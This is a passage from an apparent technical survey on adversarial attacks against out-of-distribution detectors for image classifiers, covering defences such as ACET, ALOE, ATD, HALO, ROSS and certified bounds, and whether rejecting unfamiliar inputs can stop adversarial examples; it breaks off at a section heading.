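$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x s(x^{(t)})\big)\Big),$$

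where $\Pi_\epsilon$ does the pulling back. This is a white-box attack, which requires the network's weights. An attacker without them can run the search on a different network and hope that the result transfers.

Small changes are effective because an image has so many pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Suppose the score rises or falls by 0.01 for each unit of change in any one of them. The most common limit on the change to each value is 8/255, about 3% of the range. Moving every value by that much in a random direction typically shifts the score by only about 0.017, because the effects mostly cancel. If each value instead moves in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by 0.96, or 55 times as much. A gate can therefore be very stable under random noise and still be easy to attack.

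### What a budget means here

For a photograph of a cat, the budget ensures that the right answer stays the same. The photograph still shows a cat after a change of 8/255, so any change in the gate's decision is an error.

An irrelevant image has no label to preserve, so the attacker may start from any image that belongs to no class and change it by any amount, as long as the result still belongs to no class. Nguyen and colleagues set no budget, or limit on the change, when they evolved their fooling images from random ones, and a gate should reject those images too. A budget mainly helps the tester, who knows without looking that a shoe changed by 3% is still a shoe. Without one, the search might turn the shoe into a convincing cat, which the gate would be right to accept. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 per pixel is enough to turn a plain mid-grey image into any other image.

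Published figures also make a gate look more secure than it is against an attacker who can choose any starting image. Researchers report averages over many starting images, but an attacker needs only one that works. If a gate accepts 1% of attacked images, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, an attacker with 100 starting images has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

### The worst point near each noise image

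Hein and colleagues compared two ways of training a network to be unsure about noise. In the first, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), half of each training batch consists of noise images $z$, and the penalty on each is the logarithm of the network's confidence, which is smallest when every class gets the same probability. The second, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), applies the penalty to the worst point near each noise image:

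$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_{\|u - z\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \max_k \log p_k(u)\Big]$$

CEDA is the special case where $\epsilon = 0$. The earlier measurements of how far noise must be scaled up before a network becomes confident also used ACET.

They made half the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by drawing every pixel uniformly at random, then smoothed both kinds. For ACET, they set the perturbation budget to 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 8/255, and searched for the worst point with 40 steps of PGD.

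Hein and colleagues argue that, even with a budget that large, ACET practically never penalizes the network for being confident about real digits. The arithmetic for unblurred noise supports this. A uniformly random pixel lies within 0.3 of a given value at most 60% of the time, so the chance that all 784 pixels lie that close to a particular digit image is at most $0.6^{784}$, or about $10^{-174}$. The attacked noise images also did not visibly resemble the training images.

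The test used fresh noise from the same recipe and then attacked it with 200 steps of PGD, five times as many as in training. These are the AUROC figures, with confidence as the gate's score:

| Training data | Irrelevant inputs | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Noise | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | Adversarial noise | 0.031 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| SVHN | Noise | 0.943 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
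| SVHN | Adversarial noise | 0.004 | 0.062 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial noise | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise | 0.672 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial noise | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.998 |

On CIFAR-10, the CEDA network passed the noise test perfectly. Its mean confidence on noise was 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. On the attacked noise, its mean confidence was 98.5%, and that noise outscored real photographs in about 97% of pairs. This was slightly worse than the result for the network with no special training. A perfect score on ordinary noise is therefore no evidence that a gate will reject noise built to be accepted.

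CEDA fails because, as the pixel arithmetic suggests, its random noise samples are far too sparse to control every direction in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Training on them makes the network unsure at the sampled points, and random steps away from those points change little. On MNIST, CEDA did resist the attack and did slightly better than ACET. Perhaps small images of digits give an attacker fewer options. Tests on MNIST alone would have suggested that training on plain noise was enough.

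ACET did not reduce accuracy on the original task of classifying CIFAR-10, where its error was 8.4%, compared with 8.9% for ordinary training. But its near-perfect figures come from attacks that used the same kind of noise and the same budget as in training. It helped much less with photographs. The CIFAR-10 network's AUROC fell slightly with ACET, from 0.856 to 0.852 against unattacked CIFAR-100 images and from 0.872 to 0.858 against pictures of classrooms. House numbers were an exception, with AUROC rising from 0.850 to 0.981.

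### Attacks on photographs, and the first defences

In *Analyzing the Robustness of Open-World Machine Learning* (2019), Sehwag and colleagues started from ordinary OOD images instead of noise and found that slight changes got them past existing detectors. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked copies of images from its own classes, didn't stop these attacks. It protects the regions around images of those classes, such as cats and dogs, but an attacker can start from an image outside those regions, such as a shoe.

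The natural response was to attack the outlier set during training as well. ATOM trains a network with a background class and attacks some of the outliers to push them towards the gate's boundary. Like ACET, it leaves the relevant images alone, so it offers no protection against the reverse attack. ALOE attacks both sides. Its penalty is the one from Outlier Exposure, with each image replaced by its worst neighbour:

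$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta} -\log p_y(x+\delta)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\Big[\max_{\delta} -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \log p_k(x+\delta)\Big]$$

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, argued that researchers had tested such defences too gently. ALOE's evaluation on CIFAR-10 had used a budget of only 1/255. OSAD, a defence that adds layers meant to remove the attacker's changes, had faced attacks on the classifier and not on the gate. They attacked each gate's own score with a budget of 8/255 and averaged the AUROC over eight sets of irrelevant images. With CIFAR-10 as the relevant data, some of the results were:

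| Gate | No attack | Relevant images attacked | Irrelevant images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, MSP | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| OSAD, MSP | 0.698 | 0.411 | 0.407 | 0.154 |
| ATOM | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| ALOE, MSP | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

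The two gates that did best without an attack got almost everything wrong when both sides were attacked, with AUROCs near zero. Reversing their decisions would make them nearly perfect only until the attacker reversed the direction of the search too.

The strongest claims, including that almost every earlier defence did worse than chance, come from the column for attacks on both sides. This situation is unusual because the attacker must control every input, including those from ordinary users, and the researchers acknowledge that this in effect doubles the budget. The column for attacks on irrelevant images fits adversarial outliers better. ALOE scores 0.538 there, a little above chance, which is still poor for a defence built for this purpose.

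ATD, the paper's own method, has three parts. A network already trained to resist small changes turns each image into features, a generator produces features meant to pass as relevant, and a discriminator learns to tell relevant features from irrelevant ones. Training applies attacks to the relevant images and to a set of food photographs that serve as outliers, but not to the generator's features, because attacking those made the results worse. ATD was tested against 100 steps of PGD and most of the rival defences against only 10, so its lead doesn't come from an easier test.

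### A second look at the same defences

Lyons Keenan and colleagues retested several of these methods on a shared set-up, with reduced ImageNet photographs as the training outliers and the six OOD sets that OpenOOD pairs with CIFAR-10. They used 40 steps of PGD at 8/255 and adapted the attack to methods with unusual gates, such as ATOM and ATD. Averaging their AUROC figures over the six sets gives:

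| Method | No attack | Relevant images attacked | Irrelevant images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 0.966 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| ATOM | 0.967 | 0.095 | 0.646 | 0.005 |
| ALOE | 0.765 | 0.531 | 0.590 | 0.359 |
| ATD | 0.880 | 0.661 | 0.723 | 0.489 |
| HALO | 0.911 | 0.778 | 0.796 | 0.618 |

Outlier Exposure, which helped greatly with unattacked images, has no resistance to attacked ones. ATD does worse here than in its original test, and its averages would be lower still without MNIST. With both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images attacked, it scored 0.955 against MNIST and between 0.35 and 0.46 against the other five sets. The drop suggests that ATD's robustness depends heavily on what the irrelevant images are. It doesn't show that the original result was wrong, because the two papers used different networks, training outliers and test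 sets.

HALO, their own method, separates the two things that ALOE asks for at once. One term teaches the network the right answer on the unattacked image, which is the label for a relevant image and equal probabilities for an outlier. A second term penalises any difference between its probabilities before and after the attack:

$$\text{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x+\delta)\big)$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. A weight on this term lets a developer give up some performance on ordinary inputs for more robustness. A third term, applied only to relevant images, discourages the network from keeping its answer the same when an image changes by far more than the budget. Adversarial training tends to make networks do this, which reduces their accuracy.

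A toy experiment shows why training needs attacks on both relevant data and outliers. The relevant data fill two squares in the plane and the outliers fill two more, far enough apart that one network could classify the relevant data and reject the outliers correctly, even under attack. A network trained with attacks only on the relevant data still accepted attacked outliers, while one trained with attacks only on the outliers could be made to reject relevant inputs. The network trained with both kinds of attack was the only one to resist both.

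HALO's robustness comes with weaker detection on unattacked data. Against CIFAR-100, the hardest set, its AUROC was 0.834 without an attack, compared with 0.906 for Outlier Exposure, and it fell to 0.675 when the irrelevant images were attacked. The attack also targets ordinary entropy, whereas HALO's gate uses GEN, a generalised form of entropy. The two measures are similar, so this mismatch probably matters little, but if the search worked equally well, an attack on GEN itself would be at least as strong.

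### Certificates

A failed attack doesn't prove that a gate is safe, since a better search might have succeeded. The AUROC under any particular attack is therefore an upper limit on the AUROC under the worst one. A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget can raise the score above some value, which gives a lower limit on the worst-case AUROC.

The simplest proofs use interval bounds. Each pixel value $x_i$ becomes the interval from $x_i - \epsilon$ to $x_i + \epsilon$, and a computer passes these intervals through the network layer by layer. If the values entering a layer have midpoints $c$ and half-widths $r$, the values leaving it have

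$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\, r,$$

where $|W|$ is the weight matrix with every entry made positive. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of an interval with zero. The last layer yields an interval for each output that contains every value an attacker could reach.

These intervals are usually too wide. Take two pixels with values 0.5 and 0.4, a budget of 0.1, and two hidden units, $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. The upper bounds are 0.3 for $h_1$ and 0.1 for $h_2$, so the bound on their sum is 0.4. But the two units can never both be positive, so the true maximum is 0.3. The calculation misses this because it treats each unit separately. In a deep network the overestimate grows with every layer, and the bounds for a normally trained network are useless. Developers have to train the network to keep its bounds narrow.

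*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) calculates an upper limit on the classifier's confidence anywhere within the budget around each training outlier, and trains the classifier to lower that limit. Their 2021 paper on provable detection "almost for free", with Meinke as first author, describes such training as difficult and harmful to accuracy, and certifies only a separate discriminator. The discriminator supplies $r(x)$, the probability that the input is relevant, and the final output mixes an ordinary classifier's probabilities with equal ones. Meinke and Hein's earlier method did the same, but with Gaussian mixtures where this one uses a small network. If interval bounds show that $r$ stays below $\bar r$ for every allowed change, the confidence stays below $\bar r + (1 - \bar r)/K$ whatever the classifier's output.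 With ten classes and $\bar r = 0.2$, the limit is 0.28, and a gate with a higher threshold is certain to reject every version of that image within the budget. The classifier itself needs no certificate, so it can be a large network with its usual accuracy. A change to the discriminator's design also stops confidence from approaching 1 far from the data, as it otherwise would under Hein's theorem.

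A certificate covers one starting image and one budget, which for CIFAR-10 in this work was 0.01, about a third of 8/255. The proof for one photograph of a shoe doesn't extend to another shoe, or to the same shoe moved two pixels, which changes many values by more than 0.01. The certificate also limits only how high the score of an irrelevant image can go, so the reverse attack is still possible. It is useful only when that limit is low. If the bound on $r$ is 0.95, the proof is valid, but it allows a confidence of up to 0.955, which would pass most thresholds.

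To summarise many certificates, a tester can replace each irrelevant test image's score with its certified upper limit and then calculate the AUROC. No attack on those images within the budget can push the AUROC below this value. Such a bound is useful in practice because attacks in the 2021 paper, better adapted than those in the original evaluations, broke two published defences.

### SaGD

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) reports the best figures under attack of any recent defence discussed here. Its method, SaGD, needs no outlier set. The network maps each image into two curved spaces, a spherical one and a hyperbolic one in which distances grow rapidly towards the edge. Training uses images attacked with Jitter, an attack that rescales the logits and adds random noise to its objective. An optimiser searches for weights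 at which small changes barely raise the loss. The gate scores an input by its distance from one of its nearest neighbours among the training images.

On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.958 without an attack and 0.947 under PGD. Averaged over the unattacked case and five attacks, it was 0.948, compared with 0.874 for ATD. The defence lowered the AUROC only slightly on unattacked images, where the same network scored 0.961 without the adversarial training and the special optimiser. Most of the gain under attack came from the Jitter training. The average AUROC fell to 0.804 without that training, but only to 0.945 without the search for flat weights that gives the method its name. Removing the search did raise the average FPR@95 from 27.7% to 32.4%.

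The attacks came from a standard toolbox and were designed to make a classifier choose the wrong label. The paper describes no attack that maximises or minimises the distance that SaGD's gate depends on. Azizmalayeri and colleagues had already measured how much an attack's target matters. With the relevant images attacked, OSAD's detection AUROC was 0.813 when the attack targeted its classifier and 0.544 when it targeted its gate. For ATD, the figures were 0.918 and 0.837.

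Two of SaGD's results on CIFAR-100 also suggest that the attacks were poorly aimed at the step that accepts or rejects inputs. SaGD's AUROC rose from 0.873 without an attack to 0.881 under PGD. An attack can always leave an image unchanged, so a well-aimed one should never improve the result. Another attack, FAB, left ATD's AUROC and FPR@95 identical to the unattacked figures to the last digit.

The attacks that the paper calls adaptive use APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and are not adapted to SaGD. The AUROC stayed above 0.93 under APGD with 100 or 1,000 steps, and under AutoAttack, a collection of strong attacks. More steps don't help much if the attack is optimizing for the wrong target. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, are more explicit about the same limitation and call their attacks on relevant images "non-adaptive". SaGD may well be robust, but showing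 this would require an attack on its distance score.

### ROSS

ROSS, from Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, works on a network that is already trained. It makes 25 copies of an input, adds different Gaussian noise to each, and computes an existing score such as MSP or GEN for every copy. It keeps the median $m$ of these scores and their median absolute deviation $v$, the typical distance of a score from the median. The final score is

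$$s_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(m, t) + \max(0, m - t)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{v}\right),$$

where $t$ is the value that 95% of relevant inputs exceed. With $t = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, an input with a median of 3 scores 3.5 if $v$ is 0.1 and 3.1 if $v$ is 0.5. An input with a median of 1.5 scores 1.5 however steady it is.

Using the median makes an attack harder because a change must raise the scores of about half the noisy copies, not just the score of the original image. The bonus for steady scores assumes that the scores of irrelevant inputs vary more.

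Stoica and colleagues tested attacks on both relevant and irrelevant images, partly because other methods that perturb their inputs protect one kind more than the other. PRO, for instance, searches for a small change that lowers an input's score before the gate uses it. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, PRO with GEN had an AUROC of 0.560 when the relevant images were attacked but only 0.105 when the irrelevant ones were. GEN alone scored 0.260 and 0.035. ROSS raised these to 0.569 and 0.543, which is a large improvement, though 0.543 is still close to chance.

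The amount of noise sets the balance between ordinary and attacked inputs. These are the AUROC figures for ROSS with GEN on CIFAR-10, averaged over the six OOD sets:

| Noise (standard deviation) | No attack | Relevant attacked, 4/255 | Irrelevant attacked, 4/255 | Relevant attacked, 8/255 | Irrelevant attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.660 | 0.557 | 0.448 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.711 | 0.667 | 0.549 | 0.439 |
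| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.720 | 0.716 | 0.569 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.505 |

They chose a noise level of 0.1 and call the drop in performance on unattacked data minimal. But compared with the lowest noise level, AUROC falls from 0.912 to 0.847 and FPR@95 rises from 32% to 46%. A developer who expects few attacks might not accept that drop.

Irrelevant inputs have more erratic scores than relevant ones only in some cases. Steadiness used alone as a score had an average AUROC of 0.705 with GEN on CIFAR-10, but 0.344 on CIFAR-100 and 0.384 on ImageNet. Both of the lower figures are below chance, so irrelevant inputs tended to have the steadier scores on those two datasets. ROSS avoids most of the damage because its bonus is small and applies only to inputs with a high median. ROSS and the plain median had the same average AUROC, 0.698, on CIFAR-100 without an attack, so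 much of the benefit on that dataset probably comes from taking the median of noisy copies. With an attack budget of 8/255, ROSS raised GEN's AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.037 to 0.437 for attacks on relevant images and from 0.059 to 0.439 for attacks on irrelevant ones, which is still worse than chance.

The main attacks on ROSS calculated their gradients from the base score, such as GEN, rather than from ROSS itself. Stoica and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the base score gives the attacker a cleaner direction, whereas gradients averaged over random noise are imprecise. But the median of 25 noisy scores has a gradient almost everywhere, which an attacker could use even though ROSS itself uses none. This undercuts their other argument, that ROSS resists gradient-based attacks because it uses no gradients.

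One attack did target ROSS's own score, averaging gradients over the noise. It was weaker than the standard attack, leaving the AUROC about three points higher. It was run at a single setting, on CIFAR-10 with five noisy copies and a budget of 4/255. Five copies give only a rough estimate of the average gradient, so the attack may have been weak because it used too few. Averaging over hundreds of copies at each step would give a much more accurate estimate, but would take more computation.

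## Whether rejecting unfamiliar inputs stops adversarial examples

Gates exist to reject inputs that belong to none of the classes. Adversarial examples are a different problem: a photograph of a cat, altered so slightly that a person still sees a cat, gets the label "dog". Many researchers have hoped that one gate could handle both, on the following argument:

1. Adversarial examples lie off the training distribution.
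2. A good gate rejects whatever lies off the training distribution.
3. So a good gate rejects adversarial examples.

Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017) argue in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* that training teaches a classifier nothing about the empty parts of the input space, so an attacker can alter an image until it falls there. If the classifier also learned where valid data lie, it could reject inputs that fall outside those regions.

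The argument depends on a gate that detects out-of-distribution inputs. A gate that accepted every relevant input and rejected all others would accept the altered cat image, since "cat" is still a correct label for it. The only reason to reject the image is that the classifier would mislabel it, which is Chow's reason for abstaining. A gate sensitive enough to detect a 3% change in pixel values may also reject many harmless variations, such as cartoon cats.

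### Errors on the data distribution itself

Nobody can write down the distribution of cat photographs, so it is hard to check whether an altered photograph falls outside it. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a task where the distribution is known exactly. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must identify which sphere it is on. All points on a sphere are equally probable.

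"Adversarial Spheres" describes a ReLU network with two hidden layers that was trained on 50 million points to tell apart two concentric spheres. It made no mistakes on 20 million new points. But a search using a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) did find errors. The search moved the point back onto its own sphere after every step, so the result always had the same correct label and the same density as the starting point. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error was 0.18 away on average, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

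Even a filter that used the exact density of this distribution to reject unlikely inputs could not separate the errors from other points, because every point has the same density. Adversarial examples can therefore lie within the training distribution.

A simpler network shows how errors can be so rare and so close. It rotates the input to get coordinates $z_i$ and answers "inner" if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 < 1.$$

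The classifier is perfect if and only if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. Suppose that 250 of the coefficients are 1.2 and the other 250 are 0.4, all outside this range. A random point on the inner sphere splits its squared length almost evenly between the two groups of coordinates and scores about 0.8, while a random point on the outer sphere scores about 1.35. The classifier labels both correctly because the threshold is 1. It mislabels a point on the inner sphere only if more than three quarters of the point's squared length is in the first group. A random point has about a $10^{-17}$ chance of meeting this condition, but an attacker who starts from a typical point needs to move it a distance of only 0.26.

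When Gilmer and colleagues trained this kind of network on a million points, more than half of its coefficients were outside the permitted range, yet it made no errors on 20 million test points. Training on 50 million points produced a perfect solution with no adversarial examples. In another run, they started from a perfect solution, and further training lowered the average penalty but introduced adversarial examples.

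They also proved a limit that applies to any classifier on this task. If it is right on a share $p$ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With 500 dimensions, a classifier that is wrong on 1% of points has an error within about 0.10 of the average point. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only doubles that distance, to 0.21. Three networks of very different sizes all came close to the limit. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, on the spheres, a detector has no hope of finding a telltale mark of tampering, because adversarial examples are just ordinary errors that someone went looking for.

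It is unclear how far the sphere result applies to photographs. On MNIST, a hypothetical set of errors can cover 1% of the digits and still be an average distance of 6.59 from the images. A real convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 away, so geometry alone doesn't force a digit classifier's errors to be that close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise calls the sphere result a warning about geometry, not a proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

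Even on the spheres, the right features remove the problem. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) builds such features from the distances between points. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84. A graph that connects points closer than a threshold just above 1.41 therefore links the inner points and leaves the outer points isolated. Moving a point slightly doesn't change this pattern.

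### When an ideal model has no adversarial examples

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, give two conditions under which rejecting unfamiliar inputs would stop adversarial examples. The model must be invariant to every transformation that leaves the data's labels unchanged, and it must become uncertain quickly enough away from the training data. They state the result for Bayesian neural networks but extend it to other models that meet both conditions.

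The proof starts with a model that perfectly fits a training set containing every permitted transformation of its examples. Because the model's output is continuous, each example is surrounded by a small ball in which the model gives the same answer with a probability above, say, 0.9. Under the second condition, neither of the model's two classes gets a probability above 0.9 outside these balls. Every input is then either inside a ball, where the model gives it the label of the example at the centre, or outside them all, where a gate with a threshold of 0.9 rejects it. This covers altered photographs as well as static.

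The models trained on the spheres lacked invariance to rotation. A model with this invariance needs only one training point from each sphere, because rotating those two points produces all the others. It then makes no errors on the spheres, so any adversarial examples would have to lie off them, where the model is uncertain. Gal and Smith therefore defend the claim that adversarial examples lie off the data, but only for models that have learned the right invariances.

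For photographs, a model that met the conditions would already have most of what a developer wants to achieve. No known list of transformations turns one cat photograph into every other, and a model that lacks some of them will reject cat photographs it should accept. The proof also assumes that every input inside a ball truly belongs to the class at its centre, although the network determines how large the ball is. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they have not shown that a model meeting the conditions exists, and that the relevant transformations are very hard to define for real data.

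They tested the idea on artificial digits, using a generator that let them calculate each image's density. As an attack altered the images, their density fell, even though they still looked like the originals. This supports the first step of the argument on a small, simple dataset. They then attacked a Bayesian network whose weights they sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate method that is too slow for large datasets. The attack changed the network's answers about as often as random noise of the same size did. With dropout, a faster approximation, they found regions where the network's uncertainty was wrongly low, and they designed an attack to search for them.

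### Teaching a classifier to reject altered images

A developer who can't build the ideal model can still train a classifier to reject adversarial examples directly. Hosseini and colleagues added a background class called NULL and trained it on altered images. They didn't want the classifier to reject every small deviation, so they made the target probability for NULL grow with the size of the change. They set it to the share of held-out images that an attacker could get mislabelled with a change of that size or less.

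If this share is 0.6 for some change to a digit, then with the paper's settings for MNIST, the target for the altered image is 0.6 for NULL, 0.36 for the correct digit and 0.04 spread over the other nine digits.

The NULL classifier was 99.46% accurate on ordinary MNIST digits and 97.37% on German traffic signs, close to the accuracy of the same networks without NULL. The attackers trained a substitute classifier on a small labelled dataset and transferred their adversarial examples from it to the target. None of these examples fooled the MNIST classifier, and fewer than 10% fooled the traffic-sign classifier. Letting the attackers query the target helped them little, because the target labelled most of their queries NULL.

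These attackers never saw the target's weights. With them, they could calculate which changes lower the NULL probability and include those changes in the search. Hosseini and colleagues present their method as a way to learn the distribution of valid inputs, but their tests measure only whether the classifier recognises altered images similar to those it trained on.

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, did test against attackers with full access. They began with a classifier that had been trained on adversarial examples and made it abstain on any image within a distance $\gamma$ of the boundary between classes. Their own method, Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), trains the classifier and an "abstain" output together. For an altered image $\tilde{x}$ of class $y$, one version adds the penalty

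$$-\lambda \log\big(p_y(\tilde{x}) + p_{\text{abstain}}(\tilde{x})\big),$$

which is small if the classifier either gives the right label or abstains. On ordinary images, CARL still has to give the right label. A second version multiplies $-\log p_y$ by $-\log p_{\text{abstain}}$, with a similar effect.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results in percent, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. "Fooled" is the share of images that at least one attack could alter so that the classifier gave a wrong answer without abstaining.

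| Method | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Noise rejected | Fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary distance, γ = 0 | 77.1 | 0.0 | 22.9 | 0.0 | 50.9 |
| Boundary distance, γ = 4/255 | 62.9 | 30.1 | 7.0 | 94.0 | 29.2 |
| CARL, λ = 1/2 | 82.1 | 3.7 | 14.2 | 0.0 | 55.2 |
| CARL, λ = 1 | 68.1 | 30.0 | 1.8 | 100.0 | 35.8 |
| CARL, λ = 4 | 54.3 | 45.3 | 0.4 | 100.0 | 13.9 |
| CARL, second version, λ = 1/4 | 76.6 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 100.0 | 49.3 |

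Most of the CARL networks rejected pure noise, though they had not been trained on it. Laidlaw and Feizi take this as a sign that the abstain output expresses a more general uncertainty. Three of the CARL networks in the table rejected all the noise, but attacks still fooled them on between 13.9% and 49.3% of images. The network with $\lambda = 1/2$ had the best accuracy and rejected none of the noise.

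With about 30% abstentions, CARL was right more often on ordinary images than the boundary method (68.1% against 62.9%), but attacks succeeded on more of its images. The attack comparison is somewhat unfair to CARL, which was tested against six attacks while the boundary method was tested against one.

ACET gives less reason than CARL to expect that rejecting unfamiliar inputs will stop adversarial examples. It left CIFAR-10 networks no better at rejecting CIFAR-100 photographs, and an altered CIFAR-10 photograph is much closer still to the training data.

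### Attackers who know about the detector

Other work trains detectors to recognise only adversarial examples, not irrelevant inputs. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten of these detectors and found that attackers could evade them. The detectors relied on properties that turned out not to be intrinsic to adversarial examples. Many failed even against attacks that were not designed to evade them.

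Newer detectors also do worse against attacks designed with knowledge of the detector than against fixed attacks, though they don't fail completely. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses a CLIP-style model to compare an image with 70 general prompts about animals, vehicles, food and other broad categories. The method summarises the pattern of similarities in 43 numbers, including measures of how much the pattern changes when the image is shifted or blurred slightly. A small network then uses these numbers to classify the image as adversarial or not.

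On CIFAR-10, with one model, this detector had an AUROC between 0.986 and 0.999 against five standard attacks. When it was trained only on PGD images and tested on the other four attacks, its AUROC was still at least 0.90. In a separate test where the attacks also took the detector into account, its average AUROC was 0.793, compared with 0.693 for the Mahalanobis score on the same model's embeddings. Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe their detector's result as substantial discrimination. That is a fair description of how well it ranks images, but an attacker needs only one image that evades detection.

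### Detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

Abstaining on an altered cat seems easier than recognising it. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the advantage is limited. Suppose a detector resists changes of up to 8/255. It labels the original photograph correctly, and for every altered version within that budget, it either gives the correct label or rejects the image. Then one can build a classifier that never rejects anything and resists changes of up to 4/255:

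1. Run the detector on the input, and if it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all the images within 4/255 for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

To see why this works, let $x$ be a photograph of a cat and $\hat{x}$ an altered version within 4/255 of it. The search around $\hat{x}$ always succeeds, because $x$ itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. Any image $x'$ that the search finds satisfies

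$$d(x, x') \leq d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \leq \tfrac{4}{255} + \tfrac{4}{255} = \tfrac{8}{255},$$

so it lies within the detector's budget. The detector accepted it, so it must have labelled it "cat". The same reasoning explains why a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

Conversely, a classifier that resists changes of up to 4/255 can be turned into a detector that resists changes of up to 8/255. The detector rejects any input if the classifier gives a different label to some image within 4/255 of it. Suppose an attacker changes a cat photograph by up to 8/255. The midpoint between the original and altered images is within 4/255 of both, so the classifier labels it "cat". The detector therefore either labels the altered image "cat" or rejects it. However, the detector also rejects ordinary photographs on which the classifier isn't robust.

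Searching every image within 4/255 is computationally infeasible, so the construction proves that a robust classifier exists but doesn't provide a practical one. Tramèr argues that it should still make people suspicious of detectors' claimed results. Evidence so far suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computation, and the construction needs no more data than the detector did. If a detector's claimed results imply a classifier far better than any known one, either its developers have made a breakthrough they didn't report, or they tested the detector against attacks that were too weak.

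Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and 12 failed. One was the Mahalanobis score, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a single framework for detecting OOD inputs and adversarial examples. Its results on CIFAR-10 imply at least 81% robust accuracy with rejection at a budget of 20/255, while the best classifier reached 59% at half that budget. Another detector was reported to work on MNIST with a budget larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, which would let an attacker turn one digit into another. Detectors usually failed the test because their developers had tried only fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of these detectors.

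CARL passes the same test easily. With $\lambda = 1$, it failed to label 31.9% of ordinary images correctly, and attacks fooled it on 35.8%. Even if these were all different images, it would be robust on 32.3% at 8/255. The best classifier Tramèr cites reached about 79% at 4/255, so CARL's result implies nothing surprising.

Certified results, which don't depend on the strength of an attack, closely match the prediction. In Tramèr's comparison, the best certified detector was robust to perturbations of up to 8/255 on 37% of CIFAR-10 images, and the best certified classifier was robust to perturbations of up to 4/255 on 39%.

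This result weakens the original argument more than the spheres do. If a gate that rejects irrelevant inputs stopped adversarial examples at some perturbation budget, the gate and the classifier together would be a detector in Tramèr's sense, which would imply a robust classifier at half that budget. Building such a gate therefore can't be much easier than building a robust classifier, which the gate was supposed to make unnecessary.

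### What abstention still buys

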